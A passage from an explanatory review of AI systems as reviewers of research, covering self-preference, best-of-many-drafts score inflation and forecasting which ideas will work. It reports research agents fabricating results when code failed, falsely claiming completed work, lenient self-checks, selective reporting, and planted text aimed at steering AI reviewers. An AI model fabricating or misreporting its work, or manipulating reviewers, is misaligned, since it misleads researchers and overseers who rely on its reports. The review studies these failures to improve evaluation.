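| | Average score | Share accepted | Won against its counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human papers | 5.94 | 49% | 26% |
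| Model-written papers | 6.21 | 78% | 66% |

The remaining 8% of pairs were ties. The average scores differ by only 0.28 points, but the acceptance rates differ widely because the averages lie on either side of the threshold.

On three of the topics, GPT-4o and a small Gemini model also scored the model-written papers higher than the human ones, by 0.18 and 0.35 points respectively, compared with 0.26 for DeepSeek-R1. The gap therefore didn't depend on DeepSeek reviewing its own work. If the main cause were that DeepSeek recognized its own text, its gap should have been the largest. A preference shared by all three models fits the scores better. The invented results in the model-written papers may also have raised their scores, if they were tidier than the real results in the human papers.

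Li and colleagues found some evidence of a style effect. After a model polished 40% of the text in human-written papers, their average score rose from 5.69 to 5.94. Model-written papers also had a more varied vocabulary, and across all 200 papers, more varied vocabulary correlated with higher scores (0.28 for single words). But that correlation combines human-written and model-written papers, so anything else that raised the scores of model-written papers would also produce it.

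Human-written papers whose abstracts used more negative words also scored lower. These words included "risk", "attacks", "bias" and "misalignment", which are hard to avoid in a paper on AI safety. The pattern was reversed in the model-written papers, which framed such topics more positively. This is a correlation, and the human-written papers with more negative words may have differed in other ways.

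### Did people agree?

To check the AI reviewer's preference, Li and colleagues chose the 15 pairs in which the model-written paper had the largest lead. Two people compared each pair without being told which was which. They preferred the human paper in 56.7% of judgements and the model's in 33.3%, and judged the rest to be ties.

The percentages come from only 30 judgements, of which 17 favoured the human paper, 10 favoured the model's and 3 were ties. If the judges had no preference, a split at least as uneven as 17 to 10 would occur about one time in four. Three of the 13 judges were co-authors of the study, and six had never reviewed a paper. The study used the pairs with the largest gaps, where the AI reviewer was most likely to have overrated the model's paper, so the result doesn't apply to a typical pair. However, the researchers had removed the figures and appendices from the human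 papers to disguise them, which probably made those papers look worse.

The check suggests that people don't share the AI reviewer's strong preference for the model's papers, at least in these 15 pairs, but it doesn't show that they prefer the papers written by humans.

### Revision and rejection

In the next round, a DeepSeek model revised rejected papers in response to their reviews. The average score of 22 model-written papers rose from 5.79 to 6.09, and that of 35 human-written papers from 5.66 to 6.02. However, some of the rejected papers had probably scored low by chance and would have scored higher on a second review without any revision. Li and colleagues don't report a control group of unrevised papers.

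Scores from models that had not selected the papers for revision give a rough idea of how much this matters, because their first scores should be less likely to be low by chance. The same 22 revisions gained 0.10 points from GPT-4o, 0.19 from Qwen3 and nothing from Gemini, compared with 0.30 from DeepSeek-R1. Much of DeepSeek's increase may therefore reflect chance, or revisions tailored to its own criticisms.

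People also checked these 22 pairs of papers, but only for specific complaints. GPT-5 listed the complaints in the first reviews and noted which ones disappeared in the second. Two co-authors then read the passages relevant to the complaints that disappeared and judged whether the revision had dealt with the problem. The study reports improvement on 81 of 174 complaints (47%), excluding those that needed new experiments or other practical work. The counts in its appendix add up to 194, which would make the rate 42%. Either way, some revisions fixed real problems, but a check of individual complaints can't show whether the papers improved overall.

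All the model-written papers passed after two revisions, while 5% of the human-written papers still scored below 6 after five. Li and colleagues conclude that AI reviewers undervalue these papers. The evidence is thin, because 5% is only about five papers. ICLR's human reviewers also scored them low, at around 5 out of 10, and the conference accepted just one.

### Real conference reviews

Sharma, Joachims and Dean (2026), in *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?*, looked for the same bias in more than 125,000 pairs of papers and reviews from ICLR, NeurIPS and ICML. They estimated how much of each text came from a language model by comparing its word frequencies with those of human and AI text, and called a text AI-assisted if the estimate exceeded 15%. These are the average ratings at ICLR in 2024 and 2025:

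| | Human review | AI-assisted review | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human paper | 5.12 | 5.37 | 0.25 |
| AI-assisted paper | 4.15 | 4.78 | 0.63 |

AI-assisted reviews gave higher ratings to both kinds of paper, but the increase was 0.38 points larger for AI-assisted papers. To see whether the subject area explained this, Sharma and colleagues fitted a regression:

*rating = β₀ + β₁P + β₂R + β₃PR + area*

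*P* is 1 for an AI-assisted paper and *R* is 1 for an AI-assisted review, so β₃ measures the extra generosity when both are AI-assisted. β₃ was still 0.38.

The result changed when the researchers accounted for paper quality, using one human review of each paper as the measure and comparing only the remaining reviews. AI-assisted reviews scored the weakest papers 0.4 to 0.5 points higher than human reviews did, whether or not the papers were AI-assisted, and scored good papers about the same. AI-assisted papers made up 6.2% of the weakest group and 2.2% of the strongest, so general leniency towards weak papers could look like favouritism towards AI-assisted ones.

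A more direct test compared the two kinds of review within each of 10,945 papers that had received both, which removes differences in quality between papers. The extra generosity fell from 0.38 to 0.10 points and was not clearly different from zero (*p* = 0.058). Across four quality levels, it ranged from −0.09 to 0.37 and was not significant at any level.

Most of the apparent favouritism disappears in this test, but some may remain. The regression still showed about 0.5 extra points for papers of middling quality. Among accepted papers the estimate was 0.13, with a confidence interval from −0.12 to 0.39, which includes the original 0.38. The four quality levels contained only 173, 66, 65 and 29 AI-assisted papers.

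Sharma and colleagues also had GPT-4o write reviews without human involvement. GPT-4o's ratings exceeded human reviewers' ratings by 0.63 points more for AI-assisted ICLR papers than for human papers, but accepted papers showed no such difference. The 0.63-point gap is not evidence that GPT-4o favours AI-assisted papers. The model gave almost every paper a 6 or a 7, and human reviewers rated the AI-assisted papers about a point lower than the human papers, so even a reviewer that gave every paper the same score would show a gap of about a point.

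Leniency towards weak papers can't explain the result of the simulated conference, though, because narrowing the gap between good and bad papers wouldn't make the worse ones score higher. If the human papers in *LLM-REval* really were at least as good, the AI reviewers must have favoured something about the model-written papers. The two studies also differed in how much of the work models did. Most AI-assisted papers at ICLR were probably human research with some machine-written prose, and a person decided the rating in each AI-assisted review. In the simulation, models produced the model-written papers entirely and decided every rating. AI-assisted safety research could involve any degree of automation between these two.

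### What each remedy controls for

**A judge from another model family** removes the effects of a model recognising its own text or finding it familiar. It doesn't remove preferences that models share, and *LLM-REval* found similar gaps with reviewers from three model families. An unrelated judge may also be hard to find when a project uses models from several companies.

Having a language model paraphrase every paper into one style reduces differences in wording. Both AI-assisted and unassisted papers have to be paraphrased, so that any preference for the rewriting model's prose affects both groups. The model may change the research by dropping a necessary hedge, repairing a muddled argument or inventing an interpretation, so someone has to check the rewritten papers against the originals. Researchers could instead measure length, vocabulary and hedging and adjust for them statistically.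 But if AI assistance makes the explanations clearer, both methods would remove some of that real improvement.

Matched pairs control for whatever the two papers have in common. *LLM-REval* pairs papers by topic, so the papers in a pair can still differ in quality. The experiment by Macharla Vasu and colleagues isolates the effect of wording by using two versions of the same paper. A speedup study could have a person and a model each write up the same finished experiments. If an AI reviewer consistently preferred the model's version and experts didn't, the difference would be a direct measure of the bias.

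Of these remedies, only **human checks** can expose a preference shared by all AI reviewers. They need to be blind, cover a random selection of papers, and be much larger than the one in *LLM-REval*. If people really preferred one group of papers 60% of the time, a check would need about 190 independent comparisons, not counting ties, to have an 80% chance of detecting that preference. Human judges may also have the opposite bias. At ICLR, human reviewers rated weak AI-assisted papers about a point lower than other weak papers, and some may have marked down prose that sounded machine-written.

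## Fabricated results, persuasive errors and selection by score

An AI reviewer that reads only the manuscript can catch an invented result only if the invention left a trace in the text, such as an implausible number or two tables that contradict each other. If two papers are identical word for word, but one reports a real experiment and the other reports made-up numbers, the reviewer has to treat them alike, however capable it is.

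Human reviewers usually have the same limitation, so they trust that authors ran the experiments they report. This trust is riskier with research agents, AI systems that run experiments and write papers with little supervision, because they sometimes report results that no experiment produced, even when nobody asked them to. Such a result can become a persuasive error, which is a mistake or unsupported claim presented so well that a reviewer doesn't mark the work down for it.

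### When the code fails

For *MLR-Bench*, Chen, Xiong and colleagues (2025) collected 201 open-ended research tasks from workshops at NeurIPS, ICLR and ICML. In each task, an agent receives a workshop's description of its topics and has to produce a finished paper. On ten tasks, most of them about trustworthy AI, the researchers had Claude Code run the experiments with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In eight of the ten, the reported results came from synthetic or placeholder data rather than a real run.

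In the logs, the code crashed or a software package was missing, and the agent generated plausible results to fill the gap, sometimes despite explicit instructions not to fabricate anything. Ten hand-picked tasks are not enough to establish a rate (the true figure could be anywhere from about 45% to 97%), but *PRBench* (2026) describes the same sequence in agents that try to reproduce physics papers. After their simulations failed, some agents wrote data files using hard-coded values or fitted curves. Several key figures were wrong by orders of magnitude, but the files had the right format, so the problem was hard to spot from them alone.

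Chen and colleagues also built an AI judge, which averages ratings from Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They compared it with ten experienced conference reviewers, two for each paper. On all five criteria, the judge differed from a human by about as much as two humans differed from each other, but the papers covered so few tasks that this comparison could easily miss a real difference. The judge's average score for soundness was 3.7 out of 10, and the humans' was 4.4. The judge, which could read the code and logs, found invented results that the humans had missed. The humans still caught some from the text. One pointed out that random sampling should have scored about 0.5 on a test where the paper reported 0.65.

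### Do newer agents still do this?

The best agents fabricate results much less. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Into the Unknown*, asked nine agents to write follow-ups to 15 scientific papers, mostly from US national laboratories. A scientist behind each original paper proposed the follow-up and set the conditions it had to meet. The agents knew these conditions from the start, including the rule that every number must trace back to a log. GPT-6 Astra judged each submission four times, with access to the paper, code and logs.

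| Agent | Papers that passed every integrity check | Papers that passed at least 90% of the checks | Papers that falsely claimed completed work |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 15 | 13 of 15 | 1 of 15 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 of 15 | 9 of 15 | 4 of 15 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4 of 15 | 9 of 15 | 2 of 15 |
| Six other agents | 0 of 90 | 0 of 90 | 61 of 90 |

In total, 114 of the 135 papers (84%) failed at least one integrity check. This rate measures something much broader than the 80% from *MLR-Bench*, since each paper had to pass about 18 checks on average. The most common problems were mismatches between the paper and its code (90 papers) and numbers that contradicted the recorded evidence (85). Only two papers presented hard-coded values as computed results.

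Many of the failures look more like carelessness than fabrication. Claude Fable 5, for example, planned to test four methods at two settings but scheduled them at only one. It then wrote a program that checked the finished runs against this incomplete schedule, so the program reported that 41 of 41 runs were complete and the four missing experiments went unnoticed. Lee and colleagues inspected the records of 64 submissions and found that the agent had checked its own work too leniently in 58 of them.

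Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond fabrication*, examined the same papers more closely. They describe papers that report 400 rounds of training where the logs show 320, or ten repetitions where the agent ran nine. They checked 211 reported results against the agents' files by hand. Of the 53 that lacked support, 47 appeared in the files as a different quantity. One paper, for instance, gave the result of a single run as the average of three. After adjusting for how they sampled the numbers, the researchers estimate that 81% of unsupported numbers are real results reported as the wrong quantity.

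The individual examples show that agents do mix up real results, but the 81% figure doesn't show how often they do this rather than make numbers up. As a check on their method, Alfaqeeh and colleagues slightly altered the reported numbers and searched for the altered versions. About 88% of these also matched something in the files, because the files contain so many numbers. Most of the unsupported numbers would therefore have matched something even if an agent had invented them all.

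The choice of judge matters too, especially since GPT-6 Astra judged its own papers along with those of its competitors. Alfaqeeh and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 judge 30 of the submissions. It ranked the three groups of agents (OpenAI's, Anthropic's and those with open weights) in the same order and also found the OpenAI agents' papers the cleanest by far, but it passed 12 of the 30, while GPT-6 Astra passed 6.

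All of these agents worked alone. A researcher who checks an agent's output should let fewer such errors through, though none of these studies measured how many fewer. The benchmark also contains no human-written follow-ups, and some human authors would surely fail a check that compares every number in their paper with their logs.

### Opening up the experiment

The obvious remedy is to give the reviewer the code and logs as well as the paper. Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, measured how much this helps. They ran two open-source research systems, Agent Laboratory and the second version of the AI Scientist, on an invented puzzle that could not have been in any model's training data. They tested whether a language model could detect four kinds of flaw in the resulting research: choosing convenient benchmarks, leaking test data into training, misusing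 metrics, and selectively reporting good results.

| What the AI auditor read | Accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Paper only | 51% | 0.48 |
| Paper, logs and code | 74% | 0.75 |

Given only the paper, the auditor did no better than about chance. Flaws like these come from decisions made during the research, which the paper often doesn't mention. For example, both systems sometimes created their own datasets or used only part of the data they received without reporting it. Access to the logs and code improved detection a lot, but the auditor was still wrong about a quarter of the time.

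Access to code also doesn't guarantee that a model makes good use of it. The two halves of the *MLR-Bench* judge saw the same papers and code, but often came to opposite conclusions. These are their average overall scores for two research systems on the same ten tasks:

| Research system | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Scientist, second version | 5.0 | 3.5 | 4.25 |
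| *MLR-Bench*'s own agent | 2.2 | 5.7 | 3.95 |

One judge strongly preferred the first system and the other strongly preferred the second, so averaging their scores makes the two systems look about equal. Claude Code had run the experiments for *MLR-Bench*'s agent using the same Claude model that later judged them generously. The generous scores might reflect self-preference, or Claude might have read the code less critically than Gemini did, but two judges and ten tasks are too few to tell which.

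A program can do part of this work without a language model's judgement. Alfaqeeh and colleagues built one that accepts a number only if a results file contains it and the surrounding labels match the paper's description. Of the 85 numbers it accepted, 78 were correctly reported. Claude Opus 5.5 recognised many more of the correct numbers, but it also accepted 19 of the 53 unsupported ones, compared with 7 for the program. Of the 52 numbers that both accepted, 51 were correct. However, the program can confirm only about 23% of a paper's results, and most of the numbers it fails to confirm are correct, so an unconfirmed number is no reason to mark a paper down.

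Rerunning the code is a stronger test, because the result doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of the paper. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026) uses reruns as the ground truth when it tests whether an automated auditor can tell that a reported result follows from the code. But a rerun shows only that the code produces the number. If an agent has written a made-up value into the code, the rerun will reproduce it, so someone still has to read the code. Tests with known answers can also be wrong. The same paper checks scientific code against tests written by scientists, and warns that some of those tests reject correct code.

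Reruns also take a lot of time and computing power. The submissions to *Into the Unknown* took about 14 hours each to produce but less than half an hour to judge. Part of those 14 hours went on writing and planning, which a rerun can skip, but some of the experiments needed a server with eight high-end graphics processors. For a large study, it would make more sense to rerun a random sample of papers, plus any that look suspicious.

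### Warnings that don't lower the score

Even when an AI reviewer flags a result as possibly invented, its score may not reflect that concern. In *BadScientist*, Jiang, Feng and colleagues (2025) had GPT-5 write papers reporting experiments nobody had run. Three OpenAI models (o3, o4-mini and GPT-4.1) reviewed the papers, and the researchers averaged their scores. They used 200 real ICLR 2025 submissions to set two acceptance thresholds. The stricter one was meant to accept the same share of real submissions as the conference did, about 32%. The looser one was the score above which a real submission had at least an even chance of acceptance.

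Across six sets of fabricated papers, the panel accepted 32% to 67% at the stricter threshold and 49% to 82% at the looser one. Even the least successful set did about as well as ordinary conference submissions. The paper-writing system had no feedback from the reviewers, so it hadn't tuned its papers to please them. (In the version published at the ACL conference, the abstract of Jiang, Feng and colleagues (2026) gives the highest acceptance rate as 18%, not 82%. The two figures add up to 100%, so one of them may be a rejection rate, but the detailed results in the 2025 version support 82%.)

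At least one of the three reviewers raised an integrity concern about 31% to 52% of the papers, depending on the set. Nearly all of these concerns came from o3, which still gave acceptance-level scores to between 26% and 52% of the papers it had flagged. Jiang and colleagues call this a concern–acceptance conflict. It was usually more common with o4-mini, which in three of the sets gave acceptance-level scores to every paper it had flagged, but o4-mini flagged too few papers for these percentages to mean much.

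The researchers tried two countermeasures on a mix of 50 real and 50 fabricated papers. For the first, they asked each reviewer to look for fabrication as part of its review. The share of papers with at least one warning rose from 57% to 86%, but acceptance at the stricter threshold also rose, from 28% to 44%. These rates combine real and fabricated papers, so some of the extra acceptances may have been deserved. For the second countermeasure, they asked the models only whether a paper contained fabricated or unsupported material.

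| Model and task | Fabricated papers flagged | Real papers flagged |
|---|---|---|
| o3, review and detection | 82% | 45% |
| o3, detection only | 98% | 84% |
| o4-mini, review and detection | 0% | 8% |
| o4-mini, detection only | 64% | 74% |
| GPT-4.1, review and detection | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1, detection only | 24% | 12% |

Jiang and colleagues conclude that detection was barely better than chance. That holds for most rows, but o3 did clearly better when it also wrote a review, with a balanced accuracy of about 68%. All three models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better, but they would still rely on traces in the text, which a careful fabrication may not leave.

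One way to resolve the conflict is to let an integrity check veto the score. Jiang and colleagues recommend not accepting a paper with an integrity warning unless a senior reviewer overrides it. A veto makes more sense than deducting points because a formula that adds up separate ratings lets clear writing make up for experiments that never happened. In *MLR-Bench*, papers written with Claude 3.7 Sonnet averaged 7.75 for clarity, 7.1 for novelty, 5.5 for significance and only 4.05 for soundness. These ratings average 6.1, just above the benchmark's acceptance threshold of 6, but the judge's overall score for the same papers was 4.7.

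A check used as a veto, however, must raise few false alarms. Suppose 100 of 1,000 papers contain fabricated results. At o3's better error rates, a text-only check would flag 82 of those 100, along with about 400 of the 900 honest papers, so five out of six vetoes would be mistakes. The judge in *Into the Unknown* is more consistent, since its verdict on integrity differed between repeated runs for only 11 of the 135 papers. But GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 disagreed about 8 of the 30 papers that both judged. A warning is therefore better treated as a reason for a person to look at the code than as a verdict, as Jiang and colleagues also advise.

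### The best of sixteen drafts

An AI reviewer's score can also mislead when every experiment is real and every number is correct. If authors can run the reviewer themselves, they can write several drafts and submit the one that scores highest. That draft is probably better than average, but the reviewer probably also overrated it, because a draft can score highest through quality or through an error in its favor.

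We can work out how much each contributes if we assume that scores and quality follow a joint normal distribution (both have bell curves, and their relationship is linear). Measure each in standard deviations from its average. If they correlate at *r*, a draft with score *s* has an expected quality of *r* × *s*. The expected quality of the best-scoring of *n* drafts is therefore

*expected quality = r × m(n)*

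where *m(n)* is the average value of the highest of *n* independent draws from a normal distribution. For 16 drafts, *m* is about 1.77. With a correlation of 0.4, the submitted draft scores 1.77 standard deviations above average, but its quality is only 0.4 × 1.77, or about 0.71, above average. The score has risen two and a half times as much as the quality.

| Drafts | Score of the best-scoring draft | Its quality if *r* = 0.4 | Its quality if *r* = 0.7 |
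|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.23 | 0.39 |
| 4 | 1.03 | 0.41 | 0.72 |
| 16 | 1.77 | 0.71 | 1.24 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.00 | 1.76 |

*Review Arcade* (Hatzel, Steindl and Strich, 2026) compared six models with human reviewers on 984 papers submitted to language-technology conferences. The highest correlation was 0.39, close to the 0.4 assumed here, and that was with whichever human score was closest to the model's. Human scores are noisy, so a model's correlation with actual quality could be higher. But drafts of one paper share the same idea and usually the same data, so they differ less in quality than separate papers do, which should lower the correlation. If the drafts differ only in wording, the score may rise without the research getting any better.

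Selection still improves the paper on average, so authors have good reason to do it, but it biases comparisons when one group does more of it than another. Language models make extra drafts easy to produce. If AI-assisted researchers choose from 16 drafts and unassisted researchers submit the only one they wrote, the scores will exaggerate the advantage of AI assistance. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. *Preventing the Collapse of Peer Review Requires Verification-First AI* (2026) lists selection as one of several ways this can happen, alongside deliberate manipulation. For example, the organisers of Agents4Science caught two papers containing planted text meant to steer the AI reviewers.

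Authors can also revise a draft in response to AI reviews, which is more targeted than picking whichever of several drafts happened to score highest. In *Review Arcade*, a model reviewed and edited each paper for up to ten rounds, but the overall score rose for only 36% of the papers, even though the same model did the editing and the scoring. *No Hidden Prompts Needed!* (2026) reports a larger effect. Revisions that changed only the presentation raised scores by 1.21 points on average, while repeated reviews of an unchanged paper typically varied by 0.1 to 0.3 points.

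Some of these gains may be real. On the publishing platform AiraXiv, authors receive AI reviews and can resubmit revised versions. *AiraXiv* (2026) reports that resubmitted papers generally had higher AI scores, and takes this as a sign that authors had used the feedback to improve their work. They may well have, but the scores can't confirm it, because revisions that suited the AI reviewers without improving the papers would also have raised them. Human experts would have to compare the versions to determine whether the papers had improved.

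Selection can also happen before anyone writes a draft. Luo and colleagues found that both systems they tested choose which experiments to report partly by their results on the test data, favouring those with strong test results even when the training or validation results were weak. A reviewer who sees only the reported experiment can't know how many others were left out. Alfaqeeh and colleagues describe a similar case from another benchmark, InnovationEval, in which agents trained many nearly identical models and submitted the best result for each dataset. Little of the claimed improvement remained once researchers removed this selection.

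Choosing by a single score can make the work worse. *Search Discipline for Long-Horizon Research Agents* (2026) uses the term "inversion" for cases where the higher-scoring of two candidates is less valid because it gained its score by damaging an important part of the problem. For example, a detector of harmful AI behaviour could raise its average accuracy by getting better at common, harmless cases and worse at rare, dangerous ones.

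The best protection against selection on drafts is a second reviewer that authors can't run. Suppose its scores also correlate with quality at 0.4 and its errors are unrelated to the first reviewer's. The two reviewers' scores then correlate at 0.16 (0.4 × 0.4). If the first reviewer is used to pick the best of 16 drafts, the second reviewer would on average score that draft 0.28 standard deviations above the mean (0.16 × 1.77). An unselected draft of the same quality would get the same score (0.4 × 0.71), so selection doesn't inflate the second reviewer's score.

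AI reviewers tend to share errors, however. If the two reviewers in the example correlated at 0.49, as GPT-5.1 and Claude did in the test by Baumann and colleagues, the chosen draft would score 0.87 above average with the second reviewer, three times what its quality justifies. Experiments also suggest that gains carry over between models. In *No Hidden Prompts Needed!*, papers revised to score higher with one model also scored higher with others, and in *LLM-REval* some of the gains from revision remained when the reviewer changed. Withholding an AI reviewer therefore removes part of the inflation, and withholding a human expert should remove more, provided that the expert doesn't share the models' preferences.

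## Judging research ideas before the work is done

AI research systems can propose far more experiments than anyone can run. In one study, a language model generated 4,000 ideas on each of seven topics, and about 200 per topic were distinct. Researchers later carried out some of the ideas, spending about 100 hours on each. Many systems therefore use an AI reviewer to decide which proposals to try. The agents in *MLR-Bench* have a separate idea stage.

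A proposal contains no results, so a reviewer has less evidence than with a finished paper. But anyone can test the reviewer by having the idea carried out and comparing the outcome with the reviewer's score.

### Rating ideas on paper

*Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (Si, Yang and Hashimoto, 2024) compared ideas from 49 natural language processing researchers with ideas from an agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. All the ideas were for new ways of prompting language models, on topics such as coding, factuality and safety. Claude also ranked the agent's ideas, and the 49 it ranked highest went to reviewers. For a third group, Si picked 49 of the agent's ideas by hand. A language model rewrote every proposal in the same style, and in a small test, experts could not tell the rewritten human ideas from the AI ones. Then 79 researchers wrote 298 blind reviews, scoring each idea from 1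 to 10.

| Average score | Human ideas | AI ideas, ranked by AI | AI ideas, picked by Si |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.84 | 5.64 | 5.81 |
| Excitement | 4.55 | 5.19 | 5.46 |
| Feasibility | 6.61 | 6.34 | 6.44 |
| Expected effectiveness | 5.13 | 5.47 | 5.55 |
| Overall | 4.68 | 4.85 | 5.34 |

The AI ideas scored higher on novelty than the human ideas, and this difference held in every statistical test the researchers tried. Most of the other differences were less certain. The human ideas were probably not the participants' best, since 37 of the 49 participants thought of theirs on the spot, and on average participants ranked their ideas in the top 43% of their past ideas.

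The reviewers' overall scores correlated strongly with excitement (0.85) and novelty (0.73), but only weakly with feasibility (0.10).

The reviewers also agreed with each other very little. Si and colleagues split each idea's reviewers into two halves and checked how often the halves agreed when separating the top quarter of ideas from the bottom quarter. They agreed 56.1% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. On the same measure, reviewers of ICLR papers on language models agreed 71.9% of the time.

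AI judges did no better than the human reviewers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, comparing ideas in pairs, matched the human ratings 53.3% of the time, and the AI Scientist's reviewer did so 43.3% of the time. Judging by these percentages, the test probably used about 60 ideas, which is too few to distinguish any of the judges from guessing or from the human reviewers. Because the human ratings were noisy, even a perfect judge might have scored poorly.

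The same Claude ranker had done much better on ICLR papers rewritten as proposals, picking the accepted one from a pair 71.4% of the time. Some of those papers may have been in its training data. A proposal written from a finished paper may also contain hints about which version of the method worked.

### Carrying the ideas out

In the follow-up, *The Ideation-Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) randomly assigned ideas from the first study to 43 researchers, who had three months to carry them out. Nineteen received a human idea and 24 an AI idea. The researchers could change details of the experiments but not the proposed method, and each wrote a short paper. A new group of 58 experts, who didn't know where the ideas came from, wrote 181 reviews of the papers and code.

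| Average score | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

Scores for the AI ideas fell significantly more than scores for the human ideas on all four measures. The AI ideas also ended up with lower scores, but none of the final differences is statistically significant when each idea counts once. The study therefore shows that the AI ideas lost their early lead, but it doesn't establish that the human ideas were better.

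Some of the drop may be due to chance. In the full 2024 study, the AI ideas averaged about 5.5 for expected effectiveness and the human ideas 5.1. The ideas that people went on to carry out had averaged 6.0 and 4.8, a much wider gap. If the wider gap was due to luck in the first round of reviews, new reviewers would have narrowed it even without any experiments. Measured from the full study's averages, the AI ideas' loss in effectiveness relative to the human ideas is about 1.1 points instead of 1.8, which is still a large change.

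The reviewers' comments help explain the rest. Before the experiments, many reviewers scored ideas on the assumption that they would work. Afterwards, reviewers could see how well the ideas had worked, and they noticed weak baselines, missing analyses and high computing costs that almost nobody had raised about the proposals. One reviewer was impressed that an AI idea included a study with native speakers of several languages. The researcher who carried it out replaced the speakers with an AI judge to save time and money, and a later reviewer criticised the lack of human evaluation. Researchers replaced the planned human evaluation in six AI ideas and no human-written ones, but leaving out those six hardly changes the results.

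Ratings of the written ideas also barely predicted which ones would turn out well. Overall scores from before and after the work was done correlated at −0.09 for AI ideas and 0.16 for human ones. With so few ideas, the true correlations could be 0.4 or 0.5 higher or lower, and noise in both sets of ratings would make any real relationship look weaker.

The first reviewers' error was a differential bias, meaning it was larger for one group of ideas than for the other. In a speedup study, the AI ideas would have come out 0.8 points ahead overall if proposals were scored, but 0.6 points behind if finished projects were scored. All the reviewers were human experts, so an AI reviewer trained to match their ratings of proposals would probably have learned the same bias. But waiting for results is expensive. Si and colleagues paid $25 for each review of an idea, while carrying out an idea cost nearly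 $2,700 in wages and bonuses, plus computing.

### Predicting which idea will work

A reviewer can predict what will happen when somebody tries an idea, rather than judge whether the idea is good. Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, took pairs of methods that a published paper had compared on at least three benchmarks. The task was to read descriptions of both methods, with the results removed, and say which had done better on more of the benchmarks. A pair might be two ways of jailbreaking a model, which means getting it to give answers its developers meant to block.

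The researchers trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 pairs of research ideas and added an agent that searched for related papers. On 1,585 newer pairs, this system was right 77% of the time. They then gave 45 difficult NLP pairs to 25 experts. Five experts judged each pair, taking about nine minutes per judgement. Their majority vote picked the winning idea in 22 pairs (48.9%), about what guessing would produce. The system picked it in 29 (64.4%), but the difference is small enough to be chance.

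*Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan, 2026) understates how well untrained models such as GPT-4.1 and o3 did when it describes their scores of around 50% as no better than random guessing. The researchers showed each model every pair of ideas twice, in both orders, and counted an answer as correct only if the model picked the winner both times. The paper itself notes that a coin flip passes that test only 25% of the time. Untrained GPT-4.1 scored 51.9%. If a coin flip settled the pairs on which its two answers conflicted, its accuracy would be between 52% and 76%, depending on how many such pairs there were.

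A model could also score well if the results were in its training data. To guard against this, Wen and colleagues required at least one method in every test pair to be newer than June 2024, when GPT-4.1's training data ended. They also limited the search to papers from before that date. Sixteen students checked the test pairs against the original papers. In the last of four rounds, they found errors in 2.5% of the labels they sampled.

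It is harder to rule out that the system uses shortcuts. A paper's own method usually beats the older ones it is compared with, so a model could do well by picking whichever sounds newer. But the system's accuracy did not depend much on which method was newer, and adding a famous laboratory's name to the losing idea did not make the system choose it. The researchers also had a language model suggest hundreds of other shortcuts, such as preferring the more specialised method. Across the 289 they tested, accuracy averaged 81.3% on pairs where the shortcut gave the right answer and 68.5% on the others. The system may use some of these shortcuts, but it can't be relying on any one of them alone.

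The cleanest test used unpublished projects from the Stanford execution study. The system predicted whether each new idea would beat its baseline, the existing method it was meant to improve on. It was right on 21 of 33 pairs (63.6%). Random guessing would do at least that well about one time in twelve, and always choosing the baseline might have done better if most of the new ideas failed.

### Newer models and records of past experiments

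Mule and colleagues built a larger collection of 11,488 pairs from public leaderboards and asked about one benchmark at a time. A small open-weight model trained on these pairs reached 77.1%, compared with 61.1% for GPT-5 without this training. Outside NLP, both fell to about 46%, above the 25% expected from guessing but much less useful. Another version, trained to give reasons, transferred best to Wen and colleagues' test, with 67.5%. But its reasons often became superficial, such as preferring an idea for being "more recent" when neither description contained a date.

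The latest models need no special training to do well at a similar task. Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, had three models propose 288 changes to programs for eight old machine-learning competitions, then ran the changes. Five models predicted the new scores from the code and the proposed change. Claude Opus 5.5 did best, correctly predicting whether the score would rise or fall for 82% of the 269 ideas analyzed. Its predictions correlated with the outcomes at 0.7 (*R*² = 0.49). Under the same assumptions as the formula for choosing the best of several drafts, running the idea that Opus rates highest would on average bring 70% of the gain from the truly best idea.

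The models were no more optimistic about their own ideas than about other models' ideas. Models may show less self-preference when they predict a score than when they judge quality. However, the tasks were small and the researchers ran each idea only once, so some of the measured changes were noise. The competitions are also public, so the models may have read about what worked.

Records of earlier experiments improve predictions further. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models as AI Research World Models*, collected 2,653 results from nine research settings, such as training small language models or making a model run faster. In five of these settings, Claude Opus 5's predictions had an average rank correlation with the outcomes of 0.51 without records and 0.77 with records from the same setting. Records from other settings also helped on average, but they can mislead. In one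 case, similar changes had helped in other settings, so a simpler statistical method predicted that a variant of an optimiser would help. But the target setting already used that optimiser, and the variant made the results worse, as Claude had predicted without any records.

Such predictions can already help agents choose experiments. In *AI Research Preference Models*, Foster, Al Omari and colleagues (2026) let a language model choose which of an agent's candidate solutions to run. The agent's average benchmark score rose from 0.684 to 0.711 when the model only read the proposals, and to 0.729 when it could also run small pilot experiments.

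### When there is no score to predict

An idea can be worthless as research even when a model correctly predicts that it will raise a score. In one of the competitions that Bansal and colleagues used, programs predict whether a request for a free pizza on Reddit will succeed. Claude Fable 5.1 suggested telling the program whether the data named the person who gave the pizza, and Opus 5.5 correctly predicted a huge improvement. But a named giver more or less reveals that the request succeeded, so the change seems to have raised the score by leaking the answer.

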